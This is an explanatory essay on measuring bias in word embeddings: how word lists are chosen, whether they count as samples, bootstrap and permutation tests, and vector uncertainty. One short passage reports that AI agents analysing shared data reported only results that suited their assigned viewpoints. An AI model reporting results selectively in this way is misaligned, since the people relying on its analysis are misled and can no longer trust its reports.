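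In a second experiment, they changed how often "he" appears in their copy of Wikipedia, where it occurs about 12 million times and "she" about 3.5 million. They deleted sentences containing "he" at random until it occurred one million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. At each level, they scored more than 4,000 words by each word's cosines with "she" and "he". Random deletion makes "he" rarer without systematically changing which words appear near it, so the scores should have stayed about the same.

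They did not, and the effect depended on the algorithm. In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned more female than "hostess", while "lioness" leaned male. In FastText, every group of words leaned female on average. The researchers found similar distortions for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor".

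The most extreme version made "he" more than a thousand times rarer, but in the original text the two pronouns differ in frequency by a factor of about three, so the reversals are not typical of ordinary gender lists. However, some names, unusual job titles and words for small minorities can be hundreds of times more frequent than others.

Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing two lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating parts of the text until the frequencies match. Choosing similar lists is simpler, but dropping rare words to match the frequencies can make a list represent the concept less well.

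### Running the check and reporting it

A researcher should choose the alternative lists before seeing any scores and write down why each one fits the concept. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) has useful criteria for group words: each word should represent its group clearly and unambiguously, and should be common enough in the text to affect the result. A few kinds of change cover most of the problems described above:

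| Change | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Use another published list for the same concept | The conclusion depends on whose list it is |
| Leave out one word or pair at a time | A single word drives the result |
| Use a random half of the test words | The list is too short or too mixed |
| Replace words with others of similar frequency | The original words have unusual meanings or associations |
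| Replace words with rarer or more common ones | Frequency may explain part of the result |
| Use plural or capitalised forms | The measure responds to more than meaning |

It also helps to know how much the score varies when the words stay the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, measured this kind of variation for questions. When the models answered three equivalent questions with different wording, an average of 10.5% of their choices changed at least once. When they answered an identical question three times, 6.3% changed. More than half of the apparent effect of wording could therefore have been ordinary variation. For word lists, the equivalent is to retrain the embedding several times, score each version with the original list, and compare the variation in those scores with the variation between lists.

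Three sets of group words, four lists of occupations and two ways of calculating the gender direction give 24 results. Researchers in other fields report all such combinations together, in a multiverse analysis or a specification curve. They sort the results from lowest to highest and plot each with its margin of error, as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) does for 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare. A grid under the plot can mark the choices behind each result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the grid covers the three kinds of choice that most often overturned the published finding. For word lists, a grid would show whether all the negative results come from the same list of occupations.

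Results from very large numbers of combinations are hard to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed six charts to show 960 combinations. Twenty or thirty well-chosen combinations are probably more useful than a thousand that differ by one word.

Showing the results for every list also makes it harder to report only the most convenient one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, AI agents with different assigned viewpoints analysed the same data. They tried different kinds of analysis and then reported results that suited their viewpoints, even though other agents had checked the methods.

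Agreement in 20 of 24 combinations doesn't give the conclusion an 83% chance of being right, because many of the lists share words and nobody drew them at random. The four exceptions may also be more informative than the total. For example, if all four use the only list without family words, the result may be about families.

Other people can repeat the check only if they know exactly which words the researcher used. Antoniak and Mimno recommend publishing every list in full, with its source, a definition of the concept, the reasons for the choice and a label that connects it to each experiment. The rest of the procedure needs recording too. Their own study came without code, and the minimum word frequency was unclear, so van der Togt and colleagues had to try three values. They also had to decide what to do when a listed word was missing from some of the embeddings. A complete record would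 therefore include the pairings, how often each word occurs in the text, the spelling and capitalisation used, and any words the researcher dropped, with the reasons.

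## Whether a chosen list can count as a sample

With a full record of the words, other people can repeat a test, but they can't tell from the record whether the result would hold for untested words. A researcher who finds a male lean in 32 occupations can conclude that occupations in general lean male only if the 32 represent the rest. Pollsters can similarly infer how a country will vote from a thousand people's answers because they know roughly how each person came to be in the poll, but researchers who choose words by hand seldom know this about their words.

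### The 2019 argument

Mirzaev and colleagues make the case for treating a word list as a sample in a single paragraph, which runs roughly like this:

1. A researcher can easily propose words that should fit a concept, or ask a crowd to check them.
2. It is much harder to show that the resulting list is canonical.
3. If nobody can defend a list as canonical, it is better to regard it mathematically as a sample of the canonical list.
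4. A different sample could have given a different score.
5. Researchers should therefore report how the score varies over many such samples, as well as the score itself.

They applied this to several Reddit forums, where some of the apparent differences in bias were small compared with the variation caused by the choice of words.

If a researcher can't say why a list contains "engineer" and not "plumber", readers need to know whether swapping the two would matter. But answering that question isn't enough to justify calling the list a sample of the canonical list.

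A chosen list can be a sample of a canonical list only if a canonical list exists. If it is hard to prove that any particular list is canonical, that may be because nobody has identified the canonical one or because there isn't one. Three traditional gendered pronouns can be a sample because English has a complete set of them, but there is no complete set of arts words from which to sample eight. A researcher can repair the argument by replacing the canonical list with a defined population of words. This requires a rule for membership, but the researcher doesn't have to claim that the rule is the only correct one. For example, "every job title in this edition of the official classification" defines a population even if someone else could reasonably have used another classification.

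Every item in a sample must also belong to the population. If "deer" doesn't belong among gender-specific words, a list of those words that includes it contains an error, and repeated sampling from that list will reproduce the error.

The formulas for a margin of error also require a random sample from the population. A list of words that someone chose deliberately doesn't meet this requirement, even if we treat it as a sample.

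WEAT's permutation test for significance only reshuffles the listed words, but Mirzaev and colleagues also describe it as if it already accounted for other words that could have been chosen.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had much the same argument decades earlier. Coleman argued in 1964 that experiments with words should support conclusions about other words, as well as about other people. In statistics, an effect is fixed if the conclusion covers only the items in the experiment, and random if those items stand for a larger population. Experimenters treated their participants as a sample and their words as fixed, but then wrote about nouns or verbs in general. Clark took up Coleman's point in 1973 and named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which he thought almost everyone in the field was committing.

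A made-up experiment shows why it matters. Fifty people read ten animal words and ten tool words, and we can assume that animal words and tool words in general take equally long to read. Individual words still differ, because some are longer or rarer than others. If reading times within each category have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the averages of two random sets of ten words will differ by chance, with a standard error of:

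30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 13.4 milliseconds

Testing more people doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of words, because everyone reads the same twenty words. Suppose differences between people add a standard error of only 4 milliseconds. An experimenter who ignores the words will then call any difference above about 8 milliseconds significant. But the combined standard error from people and words is 14 milliseconds, so a difference that large will turn up by chance about 58% of the time, rather than the 5% the experimenter assumes.

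In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson found that the usual tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Errors of this size are possible in practice, though probably not typical.

Clark's remedy combines two tests. One, F₁, averages over the words and treats the participants as the sample. The other, F₂, averages over the participants and treats the words as the sample. The combined statistic is:

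minF′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 6, minF′ is 4. With fifty participants and twenty words, F₁ and F₂ are both significant at the 5% level, but minF′ is not quite significant, with a p-value of about 0.053. The difference can be much larger. Schuurman (2011), a seminar presentation on the dispute, shows an effect that was significant on F₁ and marginal on F₂ but had a p-value of 0.195 on minF′.

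WEAT has no human participants, but researchers can make an equivalent mistake. Someone who trains 32 embeddings on the same text and scores the same eight words in each may get a very small margin of error. That margin covers only the variation caused by the random starting numbers used in training, not how much the result would change with different words. Using more text has the same limitation because it makes each word's score more precise without adding words to the list.

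Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists still tend to model participants as a sample but neglect to do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they clearly want to generalise over. Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that using too few stimuli can also leave it unclear what an experiment has measured. If gal–guy is the only base pair, a result may reflect informal language instead of gender, and analysing more text won't separate the two.

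### Objections to treating words as random

Wike and Church replied to Clark in 1976 that experimenters rarely draw their words at random, so it is wrong to analyse the results as if they had. They thought repeating an experiment with new words was a better way to establish how general a finding is.

Some lists also leave nothing to generalise to. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, gives the example of a test about the keys of Beethoven's symphonies. There are nine symphonies, so nobody can write a tenth question. Statisticians allow for small populations by multiplying the standard error by

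√(1 − n/N)

where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the population. If a researcher draws 40 words at random from a population of 50, the standard error shrinks to 45% of its usual size. If the list contains all 50, it shrinks to zero. Treating the eight traditional pronouns as a random sample would therefore add an uncertainty that isn't there. For most lists, though, the correction hardly matters. Even if Bolukbasi and colleagues' 327 occupations were the entire population, a random 32 of them would get a reduction of only 5%.

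Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, defended experimenters who choose their words carefully. An experimenter can match each animal word with a tool word of the same length and frequency or, in some experiments, use every word in both conditions with different participants (counterbalancing). Either method reduces the differences between conditions that come from the words themselves. According to Schuurman's summary, Raaijmakers and colleagues conclude that F₁ is enough when experimenters do this well, and that they should calculate minF′ when they can't or aren't sure they have. They see no basis for the common rule that F₁ and F₂ must both be significant.

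When a researcher compares two texts using the same list, each word serves as its own control. For example, "nurse", "librarian" and "teacher" might lean female by 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 in one newspaper, and by 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 in another. The scores vary widely from word to word, but each word leans 0.05 less in the second newspaper, so the researcher can measure the difference between the newspapers much more precisely than the bias of either.

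That precision still applies only to the listed words. If half of all occupations differ by 0.10 between the newspapers and the other half don't differ at all, the list's average depends on how many of each kind it includes. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses the equivalent problem in experiments, when only some of the items in a counterbalanced design show the effect. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Psychological Statistics) points out that restricting the pool of stimuli also restricts what the researcher can generalise to. If careful selection limits a list to common, unambiguous words with a close match, the result is about words of that kind.

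### Clark's answer

Clark's original argument contains an answer to Wike and Church. If an experimenter treats the words as fixed, the conclusion covers only those words, and few experimenters want to publish a finding about twenty particular nouns. Clark and three colleagues also published a discussion of the objections in 1976, according to Stanford University's list of his publications, *Herbert H. Clark*. His position doesn't seem to have softened since. Stanford University's *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a later account of his research, still describes experimenters as sampling both people and items, and calls the claims that result from ignoring this "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

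Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that a great many language materials have to be samples, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. They conclude that researchers should model words as random, just as they model participants.

The fact that a word list is incomplete isn't enough to show that it resembles a random sample. The ten richest people in a town are an incomplete list of its residents, but their average income is a very poor estimate of the town's average.

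Clark is right about what a general conclusion requires, and Wike and Church are right that most experimenters don't meet that requirement. Treating words as random is still useful. A difference between two sets of unmatched words is poor evidence for a general claim if a random choice of words would often produce one as large. A larger difference gives the researcher good reason to reject chance as the explanation, but the choice of words may still have been slanted.

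### Is there a population at all?

Loevinger raised a more basic objection in 1965, about psychological tests. Test theorists often described a test's questions as a sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. Loevinger replied that a population needs a rule that could, in principle, list its members. The even numbers are infinite, but a rule generates them and determines whether any given number is even. No rule generates every possible question about anxiety, so Loevinger denied that such questions form a population.

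Many word lists are open to the same objection. "Words associated with careers" gives no way to list the candidates, and two people could disagree forever about whether "ambition" and "commute" belong. But single words are easier to deal with than test questions, because dictionaries already list most of them. A researcher could take the 13,915 words that Warriner and colleagues had people rate and define unpleasant words as those with an average rating below 3 on the nine-point scale. That rule settles every case and produces a list anyone can sample from. It may not be the best definition of "unpleasant", but Loevinger's objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does apply if the researcher wants to include phrases, since speakers can make up new ones without limit.

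McDonald defends populations of unwritten test questions, which are close to what Loevinger rejected. Test theory needs these populations because it uses a person's answers to a few questions to estimate their score on all questions of that kind. Without such a population, McDonald argues, we are left with "a vicious particularism" in which adding or removing one question changes what the test measures.

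Caliskan and colleagues' two overlapping lists of male words are a good reason not to treat every word list as a stipulation. If each list defines its own concept, the two tests measure different things, and it would be a coincidence that both concern men. It is more natural to see both lists as attempts to represent the same larger set of words.

But the argument shows that researchers need a population, not that they always have one. McDonald accepts this and says that test makers have to justify assuming one for each application. They may not know what qualifies a question for membership, or be able to write more that qualify. The population also has to be large enough for the theory to work. Beethoven's nine symphonies are too few, but McDonald suggests that Haydn's 104 might be enough to treat as infinite.

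McDonald also doubts that writing questions resembles random sampling, even when the population is clear. People probably write the best questions first. Later ones tend to be weaker, belong less clearly to the population, and fall into separate groups. Something similar may happen when someone lists family words. "Mother" and "father" come first, then perhaps "cousin", and eventually "inheritance" and "custody", which are really about law. A list of eight words would stop before the less obvious ones, so it would contain mostly typical examples.

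McDonald prefers to use a model, rather than random sampling, as the basis for generalising. In this model, every question reflects one common attribute to some degree, plus something peculiar to that question. If the model holds for the whole population of possible questions, even an unrepresentative set can measure the attribute, because the peculiarities tend to cancel out. Researchers can test whether the questions they have fit the model, but they can only conjecture that unwritten questions would fit it too.

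This defence could work for some group words. "She", "woman" and "daughter" plausibly share a gender component and differ in other ways, so an average of many such words may capture that component even if nobody chose them at random. The defence is much less convincing for occupations. "Nurse" and "engineer" lean in opposite directions, and direct bias is meant to measure the average size of those leans, so an unrepresentative list of occupations will give the wrong average.

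### Populations defined by a procedure

Another defence is that the list is a sample from a hypothetical population, made up of all the words, or all the lists, that the same selection procedure could have produced. For example, a researcher might ask twenty American adults for ten career words each and keep every word that at least three people mention. Twenty other adults would have produced a somewhat different list. The researcher doesn't need a precise definition of "career", because the procedure determines what belongs to the population.

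A chosen list is easiest to accept as a sample when someone can repeat the procedure that produced it. In King and colleagues' keyword experiment, for example, each list was another draw from the same procedure, asking a student for keywords, so the researchers could observe how much the lists varied.

It is much harder to say what repeating the procedure would mean for a list that a few researchers made once from their own judgment. Other researchers with similar training could follow the same instructions, but the hypothetical population of lists depends on how similar those researchers have to be, and a single list contains no information about how much the others would vary. A more explicit procedure makes the population less vague. Another team can try to repeat "we asked twenty people this question and applied this cut-off", but "we chose common occupations" leaves almost everything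 open.

Even with a repeatable procedure, it matters what counts as one draw. If twenty people supply ten words each, the researcher has 200 words but only twenty people. Someone who thinks of "salary" may well think of "bonus" next, so words from the same person tend to be alike. Survey statisticians estimate the effect with this formula, where m is the number of words per person and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two words from the same person:

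design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten words per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 words contain about as much information as 105 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 200 separate draws will understate the margin of error by more than a quarter.

Defining the population by the procedure limits the result to the average score for lists made in that way, and the procedure itself may favour certain words. If people mostly think of stereotyped careers, repeating the task with thousands of people will give a very precise score for stereotyped careers.

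### Selection bias and variance

Variance is how much scores differ between word lists that researchers choose in the same way. Selection bias is the distance between the average score across all such lists and the true value for the intended population. Adding words reduces variance but not selection bias.

Take a researcher who wants the direct bias of occupations in general, which is really 0.06. The researcher chooses forty occupations because they are striking examples, and they average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The usual 95% interval is:

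0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.06/√40 = 0.101 to 0.139

The true value is well outside it. A longer list chosen in the same way only makes things worse:

| Striking words on the list | 95% interval | Does it contain 0.06? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.22 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.101 to 0.139 | No |
| 160 | 0.111 to 0.129 | No |

The shortest list does best only because its interval is wide. The interval for four words uses the larger multiplier that statisticians apply to very small samples.

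A researcher can get these numbers without making an extreme choice of words. Suppose that occupations' scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.06, so that most are small and a few are large. About 37% of the occupations then score above 0.06. A researcher who draws at random from that 37% will get an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.06, as in the example. The standard deviation for all occupations is also 0.06, so the spread of the chosen words looks typical.

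In this example, a single occupation drawn at random from the whole population would typically miss the true value by about 0.06. The average of the forty striking words misses by slightly more. The average of eight random occupations would typically miss by about 0.02, making it a much better estimate than the average of forty or even four hundred striking ones.

There is also a general formula for selection bias. If π is a word's chance of getting onto the list and s is its score, then to a good approximation:

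selection bias = covariance of π and s / average π

In the example, dividing the covariance, 0.0221, by the average chance of selection, 0.368, gives a bias of 0.06. If every word's chance of selection doubles, both numbers double and the bias stays the same, which is why a longer list doesn't help.

Choosing words by hand introduces no bias if a word's chance of selection is unrelated to its score, because the covariance in the formula is then zero. Taking the first forty occupations in alphabetical order, for example, would probably be fine. But people tend to choose familiar or typical words, and both qualities can be related to the score. In the GloVe embedding described earlier, very common words tended to lean male. The stereotyped words that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected from a crowd had unusually large leans, although nobody in the crowd had to look at an embedding to choose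 them.

If researchers know each word's chance of selection, they can correct for it by weighting, so that a word twice as likely to be chosen as another counts half as much in the average. Weighting can't correct for the absence of words that had no chance of selection, which in the example are the 63% of occupations with low scores. It is usually simpler to draw forty words at random from an official classification and compare them with the forty chosen by hand. The random words would give a margin of error of about 0.02 in either direction, small enough to distinguish an average of 0.06 from one of 0.12.

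When researchers compare two texts with the same list, selection bias cancels out only if it is the same in both. A historian might choose occupations that seem strongly gendered today, and find that they average 0.12 in current newspapers and 0.08 in newspapers from 1900. If the average for all occupations was 0.06 in both periods, there was no overall change. The chosen words show a 50% increase because they are better examples of today's stereotypes than of those in 1900.

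### What each kind of list supports

The way researchers made a list determines how far they can generalise from it:

| Origin of the list | What the score can describe | What variation over word lists means |
|---|---|---|
| Every member of a closed class | The whole class | Nothing, since there are no other words to choose |
| Random draw from a sampling frame | Every entry in the frame | Ordinary sampling error |
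| Procedure that others can repeat | The lists that the procedure tends to produce | Differences between one run and another |
| Hand choice from an open-ended concept | The listed words, and others only if the choice was typical | How far the score depends on particular words |
| Stipulated definition | The listed words | Nothing, since other words would define something else |

None of these rows covers errors from the text or from training the embedding, which affect even a complete list.

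Most published lists belong in the row for hand choice. Researchers who use them can follow Mirzaev and colleagues' advice and report how much the score varies, but they should call this a check on sensitivity to the choice of words. A 95% interval suggests that the method would capture the population's true value 95% of the time, which isn't justified when nobody knows how the chosen words differ from the rest. To claim more, a researcher has to argue that the words are typical, for example by comparing their frequency, subject matter and crowd ratings with those of a random set.

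Some conclusions don't need a representative list. A single set of clearly relevant words can refute the claim that an embedding contains no gender associations, provided that the result isn't due to noise or a search through thousands of words. For that purpose, researchers can sensibly choose the words most likely to show an association. The forty striking occupations with an average of 0.12 could be good evidence that the embedding associates some occupations with gender. They become misleading only when someone reports 0.12 as the average for occupations in general.

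## Resampling the words to estimate uncertainty

Mirzaev and colleagues wanted researchers to report how a bias score varies over many samples of words, but a researcher usually has only one list. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, creates new lists by drawing words from the original with replacement. Each new list is as long as the original, but some words appear two or three times and others drop out. If the original words were drawn at random, the spread of the new scores estimates how much the score would vary with other random draws. For a hand-picked list, the spread shows only how much the score depends on particular words.

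### How to redraw the lists

For direct bias, with ten base pairs and 327 occupations, the steps are:

1. Draw ten pairs from the original ten, with replacement. One draw might contain she–he three times and leave out gal–guy.
2. Recalculate the gender direction g from the drawn pairs, counting she–he three times.
3. Draw 327 occupations from the original 327, with replacement.
4. Average the size of their cosines with the new g.
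5. Repeat all this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a 95% interval.

On average, a redraw includes between six and seven of the ten pairs and about 207 of the occupations. The word vectors never change, so the embedding needs no retraining and thousands of redraws take little computing time. Redrawing only the pairs, and then only the occupations, shows which list the score depends on more.

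Direct bias doesn't show whether a word leans male or female. A researcher who also wants to know this has to make g point the same way in every redraw, because a principal component has no fixed sign. Software may return a g that runs from male to female in one redraw and from female to male in the next, so without this step "nurse" will seem to switch between male and female at random.

The bootstrap also understates uncertainty for short lists. For an average over eight words, its standard error is about 6% too small, and its 95% interval is roughly 22% narrower than the standard t-interval.

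The WEAT effect size is a particularly poor choice for very short lists. With two words in each target set, a quarter of the redraws contain only one distinct word on each side, which forces the effect size to 2 or −2 whatever the words are. Bootstrapping the plain difference between the average scores is safer.

### Why base pairs must stay together

Redrawing whole pairs of female and male words keeps each word matched with its counterpart. If a researcher redraws the female and male words separately, "she" may be matched with "father", and the difference between those two vectors reflects family as well as gender. Antoniak and Mimno's shuffled pairs show how badly such differences can distort g. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) states the general principle that each group word needs a counterpart that differs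 from it only in group membership.

Keeping pairs together when resampling matters even for a score that averages each group's list separately, as WEAT does. Suppose "home" has a cosine of 0.50 with "mother", 0.46 with "father", 0.20 with "she" and 0.16 with "he". Each pair puts "home" 0.04 closer to the female word. Redrawing whole pairs therefore always gives a difference of 0.04, while redrawing the two lists separately can give differences from −0.26 (two draws of "she" against two of "father") to 0.34 (two of "mother" against two of "he"). Nearly all of that variation comes from the contrast between family words and pronouns.

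Keeping the pairs together when resampling doesn't protect against a fault that every resample shares. Schröder and colleagues construct a case where the first principal component misrepresents the groups. In a version with simple numbers, one base pair has the vectors (−1, 2) and (1, −2), and the other has (−1, −2) and (1, 2). A word at (0, 1) is, on average, equally close to both groups. But both pairs differ more vertically than horizontally, so the first component is vertical and the word gets a direct bias of 1, the highest possible.

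Bootstrapping these two pairs gives a score of 1 in half of the redraws and 0.89 in the other half, so the interval looks reassuringly narrow and stays far from 0. If the average difference replaces the first component, the word's score is 0, and the redraws give 0 half the time and 0.89 the other half. That interval is too wide to be much use, but it shows that the two pairs disagree.

### The Reddit comparison

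Mirzaev and colleagues resampled the base pairs and the neutral words for 200-dimensional GloVe embeddings of several Reddit forums. The politics forum originally scored as more biased than the pictures forum, but the difference was probably not significant once they allowed for the choice of words (p > 0.5). The programming forum also scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference was probably significant (p < 0.001).

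Mirzaev and colleagues hedge their claims sensibly. They don't give the number of redraws or explain how they calculated the p-values, and it is unclear whether they kept the pairs together.

The number of dimensions mattered more than either the choice of text or the choice of words. This was partly a geometric effect, since even randomly chosen words became less similar as the number of dimensions increased.

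Using the same number of dimensions for every forum, as they did, removes much of this problem from a comparison, but it may not remove all of it, because the order of their Twitter and Wikipedia embeddings changed with the number of dimensions. The ranking of individual professions was steadier, at least from 128 dimensions upwards. A researcher who wants to rank texts should therefore check the order at two or three embedding sizes as well as resampling the words.

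### Sharing each redrawn list

Mirzaev and colleagues also don't say whether the forums shared each redrawn list or got separate ones. This can decide the result. Suppose eight words have these scores in two collections of text:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Word 7 | Word 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.090 |
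| Corpus B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.105 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

If each corpus gets its own redrawn list, corpus A may get word 8 three times while corpus B doesn't get it at all. The mean difference of 0.015 then has a standard error of about 0.030 and a p-value of about 0.6. If both corpora share each redrawn list, the high and low words affect both means equally. The standard error falls to about 0.002, B's mean is higher than A's in every redraw, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

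The general formula, where r is the correlation between the words' scores in the two corpora, is:

SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

SE(A) is 0.021 and SE(B) is 0.022. With separate lists, the last term is zero. With shared lists, r is 0.998, and the last term nearly cancels the others. Real texts won't agree so closely. If r were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 0.022. With eight words, a difference of 0.015 would be significant only if r were at least about 0.96.

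Redrawing the words separately for each corpus estimates how much the difference between the corpora would vary if two teams each chose their own words and each studied one corpus. A researcher who uses one list for both corpora should redraw it jointly, using the same pairs and test words in both each time but recalculating g within each corpus. The list can include only words that occur in both corpora.

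Plotting a separate interval for each corpus can therefore mislead. In the example, the usual 95% intervals are 0.04 to 0.14 for A and 0.05 to 0.16 for B. They overlap almost completely, even though every word scores higher in B. Mirzaev and colleagues rely partly on this kind of overlap when they point out that the variance within each forum is large compared with the differences between forums.

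If the lists were redrawn separately, the result for programming and politics probably still holds, because sharing the lists would normally make a difference clearer. The result for politics and pictures would be much less certain, because a small but consistent difference could have produced p > 0.5, as in the example. If the lists were shared, both results stand as reported.

### What WEAT's permutation test covers

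WEAT's permutation test shuffles the target words between the two target sets but doesn't draw new ones, so it never replaces "algebra" with "trigonometry". It doesn't change the attribute words. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) gives the test's null hypothesis as no difference between the two sets of target words in their relative similarity to the two sets of attribute words.

Suppose a researcher searches hundreds of mathematical terms, picks the eight that lean most strongly male, and compares them with eight arts words that all lean less male. None of the other 12,869 ways to split the sixteen words into two sets of eight gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1 in 12,870, or about 0.00008. Neither the test nor the bootstrap accounts for the search. The p-value would be good evidence about mathematical terms in general only if the researcher had drawn both sets at random.

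WEAT's p-values don't reflect differences between people either. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that they could not observe such differences, because an embedding combines the writing of many people.

Very small WEAT p-values can also depend on a statistical shortcut. May and colleagues (2019) explain in the *Supplementary Materials for On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that the published version of WEAT took 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the differences and read the p-value from the curve's tail. This method can give a value far below 1 in 100,000, which counting 100,000 splits could not. The draft presumably got p < 10⁻⁷ for flowers and insects this way.

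May and colleagues found that the normal curve didn't always fit their data, so they calculated p-values by counting splits of the target words instead. They listed every split if there were 100,000 or fewer, which covers target sets of up to nine words each. For longer sets, they drew 99,999 splits at random and added one that they counted as extreme, so the p-value couldn't fall below 1 in 100,000.

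### A simulation without any bias

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT makes bias seem more certain than it is, and support this with a simulation built to contain no bias. They take two sets of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words, and draw every cosine from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread they had seen among neutral words. One of their samples has an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. They acknowledge that they picked an unusual sample, but report that about 38% of 10,000 new samples were at least as extreme.

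The 38% is probably wrong. In their set-up, the sixteen target words have independent, normally distributed scores, so the chance of a large effect size follows from an ordinary t-test. For an effect size d that uses the sample standard deviation:

R = 4d² / 15

t² = 14R / (1 − R)

With d = 1.27, R is 0.43 and t is about 3.25 on 14 degrees of freedom. A value that extreme in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time, or 0.8% if d uses the population standard deviation. In a simulation like this, 38% of samples would exceed an effect size of only about 0.46.

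Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's other statistic for the same sample also suggests a much smaller figure. The scores of one target set total 0.39 more than the other's. In their set-up, such differences have a standard deviation of 0.16, so one as large as 0.39 should occur about 1.5% of the time.

The paper has at least one other numerical slip. It gives the range of published WEAT effect sizes as 2.06 to 1.81, but an effect size can't exceed 2. The 2.06 is presumably a misprint for 1.06, the effect size of the mathematics test. Anyone who wants to cite the 38% should first run the public code and check the journal version.

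The simulation is poor evidence that the permutation test is too lenient, because it relies on a sample that someone picked for being unusual. When the scores are independent and there is no bias, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of samples, as it should.

Real words are less independent than simulated ones, however, so part of the argument may still hold. The words on a career list may all come from office life and score similarly for reasons that have little to do with careers in general. If the scores within each target set had a correlation of 0.1 for such reasons, an effect size of 1.27 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, it would occur about 8% of the time, and reaching 38% would require a correlation of about 0.6.

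Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also object that WEAT averages the cosines before testing them, which hides how much they vary. When they test the raw cosines of their unusual sample instead, the difference between the target sets has a p-value of 0.02 for one attribute list and 0.22 for the other, which looks far less impressive than an effect size of 1.27.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are right that a large effect size can go with a small difference, here about 0.05 on the cosine scale. But the raw cosines in a real embedding should not be treated as separate evidence. If "nurse" lies close to "she", it probably lies close to "her" and "woman" too, so its eight cosines with female words contain much less information than eight independent measurements. Averaging them into one score per word accounts for this, and their hierarchical model is a more flexible way to do so.

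### Uncertainty in the vectors themselves

Resampling the words treats each word's vector as exact, but the vector for a word that appears fifty times is estimated from less data than the vector for one that appears fifty thousand times. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that estimates a margin of error for each vector.

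GloVe counts how often each word j appears near each word i, and looks for vectors that reproduce the logarithm of that count, Xᵢⱼ:

log Xᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, vⱼ is a second vector that describes word j as a neighbour, and bᵢ and cⱼ are constants. GloVe-V keeps the neighbours' vectors and the constants fixed, so finding wᵢ becomes a weighted regression. The fit is never perfect, and the size of the remaining errors and the amount of data determine the standard errors for wᵢ. Words with many different neighbours and high counts get more precise vectors than rare words.

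To find the margin of error for a bias score, the researcher can repeatedly draw new vectors at random from within these margins and recalculate the score each time. If the score has a smooth formula, such as a cosine, the researcher can also use a faster approximation.

Vallebueno and colleagues tried this on American texts from 1900 to 1999. They estimated the positions of "she" and "large" precisely, but not those of "rigs" and "illumination". They could not tell whether "surgeon" or "dentist" was closer to "doctor" (p = 0.10). Of three WEAT tests of gender, the one for career and family had the largest effect size. It was clearly larger than the effect size for mathematics and the arts (p < 0.001), but not clearly larger than the one for science and the arts (p = 0.11).

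GloVe-V can also influence which words a researcher puts on a list. Researchers who use surnames to measure bias usually drop the rare ones because their vectors are unreliable. Vallebueno and colleagues measured how much closer Asian surnames lie than white surnames to 20 words that portray people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Dropping rare Asian surnames exaggerated the difference, probably because many common ones belong to historical figures such as Mao. With GloVe-V, researchers can keep the rare names and let the margin of error reflect the uncertainty in their vectors.

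The methods differ in what they allow to vary:

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over words | Which listed words count, and how often | The text and the vectors |
| WEAT's permutation test | Which target set each word belongs to | The words and the vectors |
| Bootstrap over documents | Which documents the embedding learns from | The word lists |
| GloVe-V | Each word's vector, within its margin of error | The word lists, the documents and the neighbours' vectors |

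Redrawing documents can give quite different uncertainty estimates than GloVe-V does. If a rare word appears once in each of many similar documents, most redraws will contain about the same evidence, so its vector will look stable even though it is based on little data. The vector of a common word that appears in only a few documents will look unstable, because many redraws leave most of those documents out.

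Vallebueno and colleagues object that bootstraps are too slow for large datasets and don't address the sparse data from which the vectors come. The first objection is fair for resampling documents, which requires training a new embedding each time, but not for resampling words. The second is a good reason to use GloVe-V as well, but not to stop resampling words, because researchers can't infer from a precise vector for "algebra" how the result would change if they used "trigonometry" instead.

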